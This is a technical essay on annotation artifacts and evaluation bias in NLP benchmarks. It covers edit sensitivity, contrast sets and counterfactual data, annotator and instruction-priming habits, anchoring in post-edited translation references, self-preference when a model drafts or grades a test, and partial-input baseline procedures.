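As with other annotation bias, collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias, because the formula does not contain the number of items. More data makes the clue easier to detect, which is why tests of single words flag more clues in large datasets. It also makes the clue more reliable for a model that learns from the data.

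Gardner and colleagues use rejection to approximate the result of many kinds of bias, including habit, priming and skew in the source text, not as a literal account of how people write. Their definition of bias is more open to dispute. They assume that in a test of language understanding no single word should predict the label, and they apply this even to "amazing" in film reviews. Real reviews with "amazing" are mostly positive, so a benchmark should keep the correlation if it measures how well a model sorts real reviews, but remove it if it tests whether the model understands "not exactly amazing". For the invented benchmark, the 50% target for words such as "only" makes sense for testing knowledge of facts. It makes less sense for predicting how many real errors a model would catch, because real errors may well be more common in sentences with certain words.

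### When editing removes a clue

Whether editing weakens clues already in the data depends largely on edit sensitivity, the share of edits that change the label. Gardner and colleagues measure this separately for each word, among the edited texts that contain it. They prove that, under strong assumptions, a word carries no information about the label after editing only in three cases: it carried none before, exactly half of the edits change the label, or every edit adds the word where it was missing and deletes it where it was present.

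A short calculation shows why. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and let s be the word's edit sensitivity. Let a be the share of edited texts with the word that already had it before the edit. The other texts got the word from the editor, and their original labels were evenly split. If label changes are independent of everything else, the share of edited texts with the word that have the favoured label is

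½ + (1 − 2s) × a × (1/(2 − r) − ½).

The second term is the remaining bias. It is zero when r is 0, when s is ½, or when a is 0, which happens when every edit flips the word. Flipping every word in a sentence would not leave a usable sentence, so in practice a team with biased data must aim for a sensitivity of ½.

For the 65% clue, a is 1 if the editors neither add nor remove the word. The share then stays at 65% if no edit changes the label, falls to 50% if half of the edits do, and falls to 35% if all of them do. A share of 35% is as informative as 65%, but in the opposite direction.

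Gardner and colleagues examined edits to two real datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from Google searches, the median sensitivity across words was 0.43. By the formula, this would reduce a 65% clue to about 52%. Many words in the original questions predicted the answer "yes", but after editing almost none did so more than would be expected by chance. In IMDb, a set of film reviews with positive or negative labels, every edit changed the label, so the sensitivity was 1.00. The edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals.

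The BoolQ values vary widely around their median, with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.27 across words, so some words were far from one half. The theory also requires the choice of words to be independent of the label change, which is unrealistic for human editors. For example, if an editor starts with perfectly balanced reviews and inserts "supposedly" each time a positive review has to become negative, that word will reveal the label in the edited data. Gardner and colleagues therefore offer their result as a guideline for monitoring edits rather than as a guarantee.

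### What balance would cost the invented benchmark

The invented benchmark has this problem in an extreme form. All 500 edited sentences are false and all 500 untouched sentences are true, so any sign of editing reveals a sentence's label. The sign might be a clumsy phrase, a date that doesn't fit the rest of the sentence, or a small departure from wording that the model memorized from the encyclopedia.

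Suppose a benchmark contains 500 true sentences and 500 that were edited to make them false. A model detects signs of editing in 60% of the edited sentences and, wrongly, in 10% of the untouched ones. If it answers "false" whenever it detects such signs and "true" otherwise, it gets 300 + 450 = 750 of the 1,000 items right without checking any facts.

Making harmless edits to some of the true sentences reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose a dataset has 500 sentences that editors made false and 500 true ones, and the editors reword 250 of the true ones without changing their truth. The other 250 are untouched and therefore certainly true. A model that detects every edit and labels edited sentences false would score 75%, because it would be right about the 500 false sentences and the 250 untouched ones. Its score falls to 50% only when the editors have changed all 1,000 sentences,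 half of them without affecting the truth.

Edits that keep a sentence true must resemble edits that make it false. If editors change "1932" to "1957" to make a sentence false, but to "the early 1930s" to keep it true, vague dates become a clue that a sentence is true. Because every source sentence is true, a word's edit sensitivity equals the share of edited sentences containing it that are false. The team can therefore track this share during editing and change the instructions if, for example, 30 of the 40 edited sentences containing "first" are false.

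One way to match the edits is to separate the rewording from the choice of label. The editor first rewrites the sentence with a gap, for example "The bridge did not open until ____". A computer then randomly inserts either the correct year or a wrong one taken from another sentence about a bridge. Both versions have the same grammar and the same "not". This method works well for dates, names and numbers, but it is much harder to use for a false explanation of why a war began, so a benchmark that relies on it will probably test a narrower range of falsehoods.

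The extra labour is affordable. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to do a comparable task, revising sentences from SNLI. A revision took about four minutes in pilot studies and cost $0.65, plus $0.15 for each check by another worker. At those rates, 500 more edits with three checks each would take about 33 hours of editing and cost $550.

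The less visible drawbacks may matter more. A rewording meant to be harmless can make a sentence false or doubtful, so the team has to check the new "true" items as carefully as the "false" ones. The benchmark also no longer contains any of the encyclopedia's original sentences. Editing every sentence makes the comparison between the two labels fairer but the text less realistic, so the benchmark is better suited to measuring factual knowledge than to measuring how well a model would proofread the original.

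### Contrast sets and counterfactual edits

Many researchers have used edits to deal with clues in existing datasets. They change an item just enough to change its label, then test the model on both versions. A model that relies on a word the editor left alone will tend to give the same answer both times and get one wrong.

In their 2020 paper on contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues edited test items from ten datasets by hand. In one item, changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of two events in an astronaut's career. They recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits themselves, because crowd workers may not know which abilities it tests. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, since this would bias the edits towards that model's weaknesses. For many of the datasets, roughly 1,000 edited items took about a week of one person's work. The best models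 of the time did worse on these items, by up to 25% in some cases.

Gardner and colleagues also propose a stricter score, contrast consistency, which gives credit only if a model answers every item in a set of related items correctly. This score is not comparable with ordinary accuracy, because a model that gets each item right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get every item right in only about 66% of sets of four (0.9⁴). A low score on a contrast set shows that a model gets the task wrong somewhere, but a high score is less conclusive, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, because a few edits cannot cover all the ways a sentence could change.

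Kaushik and colleagues wanted to break up clues in training data as well. They asked workers to revise film reviews from IMDb so that positive ones became negative and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. If a dataset includes each review together with its revision, any word that the editors leave alone appears equally often under both labels. A film's genre, for example, no longer predicts the verdict. Kaushik and colleagues trained a small neural network (a bidirectional LSTM) on different versions of the data:

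| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The combination clearly worked best. The drop in the first row confirms that the network had learned patterns that no longer held after editing. But such a drop overstates how poorly a model would do on neutral text. Every edit changes the label, so a word that pointed to the right answer 65% of the time in the originals would do so only 35% of the time in the revised copies. In neutral text, the figure would be 50%.

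In the second row, a network trained on revised reviews did badly on original ones, and it scored higher on revised reviews (89.1%) than the first network did on originals (79.3%). The editors probably left clearer signals than ordinary reviewers do. Some of the common edits were conspicuous, such as putting praise in scare quotes or changing "3 stars" to "8 stars". The accuracy of BERT, a stronger model, fell less on film reviews, but on SNLI it was more than 30 points lower on pairs with a revised premise than on the original pairs.

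The NLI data provide better evidence for such edits. Saxon and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the hypotheses from the combined original and revised pairs. It scored 39.0%, just above the 33.9% for always giving the most common label. This is far below the 71.6% for SNLI, although RoBERTa had only about 8,300 pairs to learn from, compared with 550,000 for SNLI.

The dataset's design explains much of the low score. For each original pair, workers revised the premise twice and the hypothesis twice, once for each of the two other labels. Three of the five resulting pairs share the original hypothesis but have different labels, so a model that sees only the hypothesis gets exactly one of those three right. If the test set had the same make-up, an overall score of 39.0% implies about 47% on the pairs with a newly written hypothesis, and RoBERTa's score of 41.9% from premises alone implies about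 55% on those with a newly written premise. The editors' new sentences therefore seem to contain clues to the label, which the overall scores understate because they also count the repeated sentences.

Small edits also limit what a dataset covers. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that they lead to simplistic changes. In that study, a language model wrote looser revisions of reviews, and in some settings these were better training data than revisions by people. Better training data does not necessarily make a better test, though. A test needs a trustworthy label for each item, and a large rewrite makes it harder to tell which change affected the model's answer.

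For a new benchmark, the best use of such edits is to keep each original beside its edited version and report scores on both. This neutralises clues in the source text but not the habits that editors bring to the changed words, and those habits are the main problem in the invented benchmark.

### How much editors differ

Two people given the same sentence and the same goal rarely make the same edit, so most of what an editor changes is a matter of choice. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two workers and compared the positions of the words they changed. On average, both workers had changed only 25.5% of the positions that either had changed. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words or word pieces) and 16.2% for the longest reviews.

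Edits with different wording can still receive the same label. In *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), workers edited restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as the service from bad to good. Five people then rated each text from one to five stars. For 176 combinations of review and goal, the dataset contains two edits, presumably by different workers. In 132 of these pairs, a majority of raters agreed on a rating for each edit, and in most of those 132 the two ratings were no more than one star apart.

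Abraham and colleagues consider this a minor effect, and it is if the label is only positive or negative, but one star is a large difference on a five-star scale. Changing the service from bad to good raised the rating by 0.98 stars on average, and changing the noise level from bad to good raised it by 0.72. A one-star difference between two edits with the same goal is therefore as large as the effect of the change workers were asked to make. Some of the difference comes from the raters rather than the editors, since it was usually small when Abraham and colleagues averaged all five ratings instead of taking the majority.

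People who write whole sentences leave more of their own writing habits in the data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether BERT could learn the habits of individual writers in MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few people had written most of the questions in the latter two, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

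BERT identified the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA from their questions with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. F1 combines the share of a writer's items that a model finds with the share of its attributions that are right, and 1 is perfect. The scores for MultiNLI were below 0.5. Adding the writer's identity to each item raised BERT's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4% and on MultiNLI from 82.9% to 84.5%. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by less, and that rise could be due to chance.

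Geva and colleagues then held out all the items by a group of less productive writers, trained BERT on the rest, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. They did this for five such groups in each dataset. In OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. In the other two datasets, it fell for about half the groups and rose for the others.

To test whether some writers simply produce harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's items into the training data. If the items were hard in themselves, this should have made little difference. In both question-answering sets, BERT's accuracy on the writer's remaining items rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, so it had lacked knowledge of the writer's habits rather than some general skill. In MultiNLI the change was marginal, probably because that dataset has far more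 items and spreads them more evenly across writers.

These results come from a small model trained on thousands of items written by the same people. A current model that answers without such training has less opportunity to learn a writer's habits. The risk returns if the benchmark's developers publish a training set by the same writers, or put some of those writers' items in the prompt as examples. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test data.

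Workers seem to be harder to identify from their edits than from their free writing. Abraham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to identify the ten most productive workers in CEBaB, and its accuracy was 14%, compared with 10% for random guesses. This is probably because much of an edited review is still the original customer's prose. The edits could still contain clues to the label, however, because editors may all share the same habit.

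### Habits that come from the instructions

The instruction sheet is the most obvious source of shared habits. SNLI's guidelines included one worked example, the caption about two dogs running through a field. Gururangan and colleagues point out that its entailed hypothesis contains "animals" and "outdoors", which are also typical of entailment in the finished data, and that its neutral hypothesis adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"), as neutral hypotheses often do. They think the example probably primed the workers.

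Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same effect in 14 benchmarks, most of them for question answering. They read the examples in each set of instructions, found the most common pattern of words, and counted how often it appeared in the finished data. On average, 73% of the examples followed the pattern, and so did about 61% of the items that workers then wrote. In Quoref, a test of whether models can work out who or what a passage refers to, 36% of the examples asked for a name with a phrase such as "What is the name", as did 60% of the test questions.

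A common pattern isn't necessarily a copied one. People who need a question about duration will often begin with "How long" anyway. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment in which graduate students wrote questions from the instructions of two benchmarks, with and without the examples:

| Task and pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of events: "how long" | 68% | 38% |
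| Quoref: "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

Only ten students took part, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain, but they are large and in the expected direction. The 38% also shows that some of the repetition comes from the task itself, not from the instructions.

The effect on scores was moderate. Parmar and colleagues trained several models on full training sets and compared their scores on test questions with and without the pattern. The smaller version of the model T5 scored an average of 4.0 points higher on questions with the pattern, and the larger version scored 1.4 points higher. For another model, BART, the gap was 4.9 points in both sizes. The questions without the pattern may also have been harder, so the instructions may not explain all of these gaps.

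Repeated patterns narrow what a benchmark tests even when they don't reveal the label. If nearly all questions about duration begin with "How long", the benchmark cannot show whether a model understands "For how many years". In the invented benchmark, if the only example on the instruction sheet changed a date, editors would probably write hundreds of false dates and few false causes.

Editors may misunderstand the task if they see no examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a varied pool of examples and giving each person a different random selection. Variety matters more than the number of examples, since in several benchmarks with relatively many examples, workers used the pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions. *Competency Problems* also suggests reducing priming by prompting writers with pictures instead of text, or by giving them random words to include.

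### When more editors help

Hiring more editors dilutes each editor's habits if those habits are independent. Suppose one of ten editors rejects 46% of true sentences with "only", and the other nine have no such habit. Each editor starts with 200 candidate sentences containing "only", half of them true and half false. Together they keep 1,000 false and 954 true sentences, so a sentence with "only" is false 51% of the time, compared with 65% for the first editor alone. With many editors, some habits will also have opposite effects and cancel out.

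This fails when the editors' habits have a common cause. If the instruction sheet gives all ten editors the same preference, the share is 65% for each editor and for the group. Gardner and colleagues mention common word usage and social stereotypes as other causes that no pool of writers can fully escape. In the invented benchmark, the assignment is another shared cause. Every editor is told to make sentences false, so a thousand editors would leave the same link between editing and falsehood as ten.

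Dilution also works less well when a model can recognise individual editors, as BERT did in CommonsenseQA. If one editor uses a word in false sentences and another uses it in true ones, the word predicts nothing in the pooled data, but a model that can tell the two editors apart can still use it to predict the label.

Language models can also make different editors' work similar. If ten editors ask the same model for suggestions, the phrases it produces most often may turn up in the work of all ten, and a count of editors will overstate how many independent sources the benchmark has. EuroLLM's nine-point advantage on the machine-written Romanian pairs is consistent with this concern, but could also result from the filtering. Recording which editors used which model for which items is a sensible precaution. Editors who start from a complete machine draft also tend to stay close to it, a problem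 known as anchoring.

### Feedback while people write

A team can also catch writers' habits while the work is under way. The FEVER team did this simply by highlighting edits that contained "not". *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes a much more elaborate system called VAIDA. As someone writes an NLI hypothesis, VAIDA compares it with the items already in the dataset and shows a red, yellow or green light for each of seven properties, including new vocabulary, repeated phrases, overlap between premise and hypothesis, and how often phrases occur under each label. The writer can revise the item by hand or accept a suggested word. An analyst then approves, changes or rejects it.

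Arunkumar and colleagues tried VAIDA with 23 writers and 8 analysts, who produced 345 items under five versions of the system. They report that the level of artifacts fell by 45.8%. Writers found the work less demanding than with an ordinary form. Afterwards, they could name some of the patterns to avoid, such as sentences that are longer under one label than another.

The 45.8% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because artifacts appear to be measured with the same index that controls the coloured lights. People who see a light turn red will change the sentence until it turns green, whether or not the change removes a clue that a model could use. Models scored lower on the new items, with a drop of 31.3% for BERT and 15.0% for GPT-3 when analysts had also altered the items with a program designed to fool models. The lower scores could be due to fewer clues, stranger sentences or more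 doubtful labels. A more convincing test would be to train a new classifier on the hypotheses alone and compare its accuracy on items written with and without feedback. That would take far more than 345 items, and Arunkumar and colleagues have left a full-scale trial for later.

For the invented benchmark, a simple running count would provide most of the benefit. After every 100 edits, the team could list the words and types of edit whose sensitivity is furthest from one half, and adjust the next batch of assignments. The team may do better to show this list to the person who assigns the edits than to the editors, because editors who learn that "not" is too common in false sentences may all switch to "never".

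## Correcting machine drafts

Anchoring matters most when a machine writes the whole draft and a person only corrects it. A translator starting from scratch chooses among many good wordings, but a post-editor has little reason to replace an acceptable phrase with the one they would have chosen. The corrected text can be an excellent translation, but if a benchmark uses it as the reference translation, systems lose points for departing from the draft. This favors the system that wrote the draft, because its output departs from it least.

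Translation edit rate (TER) illustrates this advantage. It is the smallest number of edits needed to turn a system's output into the reference translation, divided by the number of words in the reference. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a block of words. A lower rate is better. Suppose a system drafts a ten-word sentence and a post-editor replaces two of the words. The draft's TER against the corrected sentence is 2/10 = 0.2. A second system's translation is just as good as the draft but differs from the corrected sentence in five words, so its TER is 0.5. Both might have scored 0.5 against a translation written from scratch. Systems that resemble the drafting system tend to choose similar words, so they gain too, though usually by less.

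TER is erratic on short texts. One changed word gives a rate of 0.33 in a three-word button label and 0.03 in a thirty-word sentence. *LocQE* (2026) deals with many short segments, so it measures the distance between drafts and post-edits with a character-based score instead.

### Recent evidence from translation

In *StalePO*, researchers at Amazon measured anchoring in 24,220 English–Hindi segments. Post-editors had corrected drafts from an older translation system. The researchers compared the corrected texts with those drafts and with the output of a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, which had played no part in the work:

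| | Older system, which wrote the drafts | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean TER against the post-edits | 0.426 | 0.517 |
| Median TER | 0.379 | 0.500 |
| Share of post-edits closer to this system | 55.3% | 23.7% |

The other 21.0% were equally close to both. The researchers describe the newer model as better on most aspects of quality, so superior drafts probably don't explain the gap. They also selected segments in which the post-editor had changed the style or punctuation. That would exclude unedited drafts, so the gap may be larger in ordinary post-editing.

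The researchers then trained the newer model in several ways and scored each version on 5,000 test segments, using post-edits as the references. Training it to imitate post-edits raised its BLEU score from 37.4 to 45.8, but the share of translations that passed all seven of the researchers' quality checks rose by only 1.8 percentage points. Their own training method raised that share by 14.9 points but produced the lowest BLEU score of all, 36.4.

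The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the quality checks. Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points for the new method, but they did not rate the competing methods, so the rest of the ranking depends on the model's ratings. The low BLEU score may be partly justified, because the translations became less accurate (by 3.5 points on the translators' count) even as their style and fluency improved. But translations also lost points against the references for following the style guide, as with the Hindi word for "enter".

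Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026), in *INDICQE-APE*, found that references of this kind reward changing little. They asked two language models to improve machine-translated drafts and had a third, sarvam-t, translate the source text afresh. The references were human post-edits of the same drafts. The scores below are edit rates counted in characters and multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

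| English to | Drafts the post-editors left untouched | Score of the unedited draft | Score of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.5% | 44.5 | 34.4 |
| Marathi | 12.2% | 26.1 | 36.5 |
| Tamil | 29.1% | 43.4 | 54.5 |
| Malayalam | 30.8% | 31.1 | 37.8 |

Leaving the machine drafts unchanged scored better than every system in three of the four languages. If the post-editor made no changes to a draft, that draft gets a perfect score, and any change a system makes to it counts as an error, however good the change is.

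CometKiwi, a metric that compares a translation with its source instead of a reference, scored the systems above the unedited drafts in eleven of twelve comparisons. It ranked sarvam-t first in all four languages, while scoring against the post-edited references put sarvam-t first in Hindi and last in the other three. The references therefore probably account for much of sarvam-t's low rankings, though the systems may also have added real errors that CometKiwi missed. Kanojia and colleagues recommend reporting the unedited draft's score beside those of the systems, which takes almost no extra work.

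### The Czech reference of 2020

Post-edited references can also enter a benchmark without its organisers' knowledge. In 2020 the organisers of WMT told translation agencies to work from scratch and warned that they could detect post-editing. One agency nevertheless post-edited the output of an online system, known in the competition as Online-B, to translate a test set of 130 English news articles into Czech, and the organisers did not notice.

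Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021), in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, became suspicious because Online-B had the highest BLEU score, 41.1, while the system that human judges rated best had only 35.9. When they scored the systems against two new translations they had commissioned, Online-B scored lower than the other system both times, by 31.1 to 36.5 and by 26.4 to 30.2.

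They used two methods to find the affected articles:

1. Compute Online-B's BLEU score against the official reference and subtract the score of another good system that the agency could not have used. A positive result suggests post-editing.
2. Measure how similar the official reference is to Online-B's output, and subtract its similarity to independent human translations. Again, a high result is suspicious.

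The first method gave a positive result for 104 of the 130 articles (80%), and the second ranked the articles in a similar order. A positive result for one article proves little, since Online-B may have translated that article well, but a weaker system should not come out ahead on so many articles.

The agency's text also contained errors that a person translating from scratch would be unlikely to make. The reference had the same misspelling as Online-B's output, "Endeavour" for the company name "Endeavor". The post-editor also misread a clumsy machine-translated sentence and added a preposition, which turned "Taco Tuesday", a custom of eating tacos on Tuesdays, into the name of a restaurant. The agency later admitted that it had post-edited machine output.

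The post-edited reference did not affect the official ranking because WMT's human judges compared each translation with the English source. Raters who did not know where the translations came from gave the post-edited text 8.17 out of 10, compared with 5.62 for Online-B and 7.39 for the best system. Although the post-editor had done good work, anyone who relied on BLEU with this reference would have picked the wrong system.

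### Which drafts make acceptable references

Before neural translation became standard, Popović, Arčan and Lommel (2016), in *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation*, tested how much the choice of draft matters. Professional translators corrected the output of four systems, two statistical and two based on hand-written rules. Every system scored highest on BLEU against post-edits of its own output. One statistical system scored 35.4 against its own post-edits, 25.8 against those of the other statistical system, and 19.4 against those of either rule-based system, so using a related system's post-edits also raised its score.

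Human judges also ranked that system the worst of the four. When its post-edits served as the reference, the correlation between BLEU scores and human rankings was −0.99, which is almost exactly the wrong order. Post-edits of the best system gave 0.75, and all four sets together gave 0.92. With an independent translation as the reference, the correlation was −0.15 for BLEU but 0.93 for a character-based score. Correlations across four systems are very rough, but Popović and colleagues sensibly advise using drafts from a strong system outside the comparison or combining post-edits of several good ones.

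Another option is to reword the reference. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell tried this with human translations in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020). Human translations also tend to follow the source text's word order and phrasing. In a first trial with 100 sentences, linguists made only minor changes. The researchers then asked them to paraphrase as much as possible. The linguists were told to note the key ideas, write a new version without looking at the old one, and then change any phrases that were still too similar.

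For 22 English–German systems, Kendall's tau between BLEU and human ratings rose from 0.72 with the official reference to 0.79 with its paraphrase. Paraphrasing a second reference raised it only from 0.76 to 0.77. Using all four texts together gave 0.75, so adding references helped less than using a better one. Raters scored the paraphrases as slightly less faithful to the source, at 81.8 out of 100 against 85.3 for the official reference, possibly because free translations are harder to check.

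Paraphrasing should remove most of a machine's wording too, although Freitag and colleagues did not test it on post-edited drafts. It would not remove mistakes in meaning, because someone who rewords the Czech text without reading the English will keep an error such as the restaurant called "Taco Tuesday".

### Questions drafted by a language model

Most question-answering benchmarks don't require a model to match the wording of a reference, but the model that drafted the questions can still have other advantages. It may write questions on subjects, or in a style, that it handles well. If it writes a wrong answer into the key, it may well give the same answer when tested and be marked correct.

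Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured all three effects. Each of seven models wrote benchmarks and was then tested on all of them. To allow for differences in difficulty, Yuan and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of the seven. This ratio was higher on a model's own benchmark than on an established one, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. At an average accuracy of 60%, those are gains of about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

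| Source of the gain, measured separately | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The parts add up to more than the whole, so they probably overlap. Some of these measurements used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators, and the language-understanding benchmark MMLU-Pro contains wrong answer options written by a language model. The ranking is still the same in both subjects, with wrong labels first by a wide margin. People who correct a model's draft should therefore spend most of their time on the answer key.

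Reviewers will not catch every mistake in a machine draft. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 questions and gets 50 of the answers wrong. When it takes the test, it repeats 40 of those mistakes and gets credit for them. Another model makes 10 of the same mistakes, so the bad labels give the drafting model an advantage of three percentage points. If reviewers correct 35 of the 50 labels at random, the expected advantage falls to 0.9 points. In practice, reviewers are more likely to miss plausible mistakes, which may be the ones that the drafting model repeats most reliably.

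Reviewers can also come to agree with the machine. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) had people label quotations on subjective questions, either unaided or after seeing a model's suggestions. Llama's average F1 score was 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, about 0.35 higher than against the unaided labels. The effect should be smaller for questions with a definite answer, unless the reviewer can't easily check it.

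Correcting other faults may leave the drafting model's advantage unchanged. For *DisastQA* (2026), a benchmark on disaster management, experts often had to fix vague questions, missing facts and implausible wrong options. These fixes improve the items, but the subject of each question still comes from the model.

Translated exam questions are a milder case, because the answer key comes from the original exam and the machine supplies only the wording. The closest evidence is in the last row of the table, where each model paraphrased human questions without changing the answers. The gains of 0.021 and 0.006 suggest that drafting the translation of a multiple-choice exam gives a model only a small advantage on it. Translation may have larger effects than paraphrase in languages the models write badly. A mistranslation can also make the original label wrong, so reviewers still need to check the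 label against the translated question.

Bias grows when the model that drafts a test also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts, mostly in languages with little training data, and each model then translated all the texts into English. When an independent metric graded the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own test than on the other two. When the model that wrote the test also graded the translations, the difference was 0.26 to 0.55 places, and on average each model ranked itself first. No person corrected the texts, many of which were repetitive, so these figures may overstate the bias in a carefully edited benchmark.

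### Detecting machine editing

A team that buys translations or edits may want to know whether a machine was involved. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested detectors on 273,420 texts that language models had produced by editing human documents. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written or machine-edited text higher than a random human one (0.5 is guessing). A classifier that used 14 simple measures of style, such as the variety of words, had an AUC of 0.97 on fully machine-written text but 0.80 on edited text. EditLens, a neural network built to detect editing, had an AUC of 0.97 on edited text. It caught 91% of edited documents while wrongly flagging 5% of human ones.

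If a language model made all the false sentences in the invented benchmark and nobody edited the true ones, detection this good would give a score of 93% from signs of editing alone, compared with 75% in the earlier example. A single sentence contains much less evidence than a whole document, so the real figure would probably be lower.

These tests concern machine edits to human text, but in post-editing, people revise machine text. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that estimates, word by word, how much AI editing a text contains, and also tests it on machine text that people had revised. After revision, the estimate fell in 66.5% of cases in one dataset and 96.8% in another, where the revisers were professional writers. Human correction therefore tends to make the machine's contribution harder to detect, and a low score is poor evidence that a translator worked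 from scratch. For short items, a better method is to compare the text with the output of likely drafting systems, as Kloudová and colleagues did, if the team can still obtain that output.

### Choosing how to produce the text

Writing from scratch avoids anchoring, but it is expensive and does not guarantee better text. In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) had experts score translations by the number and severity of their errors, so lower scores are better. New professional translations scored 3.79 for English to German and 2.05 for Chinese to English, while corrected drafts from the top-ranked systems scored 2.98 and 1.87. The improvement depended on a strong draft, since corrected drafts from middling systems scored 3.83 and 2.23, slightly worse than new translations. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a corrected draft at 60% of a new translation, a figure they assumed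 from industry practice and did not measure.

In the same study, asking a language model to revise a new human translation gave scores of 2.76 and 1.82 with no extra human labour. Because the revision starts from a person's wording, it should favour the revising model less than a full machine draft would, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether it favours that model at all. Automatic revision also needs checking. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that a machine post-editor changed far more than its instructions allowed, and uses it for only 29 documents that needed repair.

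Using several drafting systems divides the advantage among them. In the ten-word example, a system has a TER of 0.2 on its own corrected drafts and 0.5 on those of others. If four such systems each draft a quarter of the items, each averages 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.425. The four are then level with one another, and their lead over an outside system shrinks from 0.3 to 0.075. This takes no more post-editing than drafting with a single system. Correcting all four drafts of every item, as in the study by Popović and colleagues, would cost about 2.4 times as much as one translation from scratch at the assumed rate.

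*MotiveBench* (2025) takes its questions from several models to limit the influence of any one. Yuan and colleagues also used several models, had them reword one another's questions and check one another's answers, and gave less weight to models whose benchmarks disagreed with the rest. Together these steps raised the correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833, but they cannot remove a bias that all the models share.

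If post-editors choose among several drafts, the team should hide which system wrote each one. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) examines a dataset whose post-editors saw nine drafts with system names and automatic quality scores. The post-editors do not seem to have followed the scores, since the system whose drafts were closest to the final texts ranked fifth by average score. The names could still have influenced them.

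A team can also score translations without a reference. This saves writing one, but the metric introduces its own biases. *Penalizing Length* (2025) finds that these metrics are biased by a translation's length, and that access to a reference reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. *In the Blind* reports that learned metrics had favored fluent text in the wrong language, such as Russian where the task called for Kazakh. Kanojia and colleagues found that the metric that correlated best with human ratings within each language gave misleading comparisons between languages. If a language model does the scoring, it should at least come from a different family than the models under test, and people should check a sample of its scores.

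Post-editing is reasonable when the drafting system won't be tested on the benchmark, or when the score doesn't depend on matching the corrected wording. For the invented benchmark, a language model could draft both the harmless edits and the false ones, so that its style appears under both labels, and people could check each sentence against a reliable source. The team should still leave the drafting model out of the main ranking, or report its score separately, because it may be more accurate on the subjects it selected for editing.

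## Testing whether items can be answered with the question hidden

Researchers can check any set of items with a partial-input test, which hides part of each item and measures how often a model still finds the right answer. If the hidden part is necessary, the model should do no better than chance. The 67% that fastText scored on SNLI came from such a test, in which the classifier received only the hypotheses. In multiple-choice benchmarks, testers usually hide the question and give the model only the answer options.

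### How to run the test

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the basic procedure, which is to remove the same part from every item, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training items, and test it on the reduced test items. A careful version has six steps.

1. Decide what to hide. In NLI this is usually the premise, in fact-checking the evidence, and in multiple choice the question. An item in the invented benchmark is a single sentence, so there is no question to hide. The team can hide its content instead, and give a classifier only measurements of its form, such as the number of words and negations.

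2. Choose a model. A simple classifier with a few counted features knows nothing about the world, so if it succeeds, the form of the text must give away some answers. A strong language model can find more, but it may be using knowledge. It is worth running one of each.

3. Divide the items into five parts, called folds, and keep related items in the same fold. The classifier trains on four folds and predicts the fifth, and this repeats until it has predicted all five. Two answers to the same question share a topic and many words, so a classifier that has trained on one already knows something about the other. The same is true of two edited versions of one sentence.

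4. Compare the result with guessing. Accuracy is misleading when the labels are uneven. OpenBookQA has three wrong options for each right one, so a classifier that calls every option wrong is 75% accurate. AUC avoids this problem, because guessing gives 0.5 whatever the mix of labels.

5. Repeat the whole test with shuffled labels. For paired answers, toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap "correct" and "incorrect". After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that did at least as well as the real labels, divided by one plus the total number of shuffles.

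6. Report an interval. Draw whole pairs at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and recompute the score. The middle 95% of many such scores is the interval. Drawing single answers instead of pairs would treat related answers as independent.

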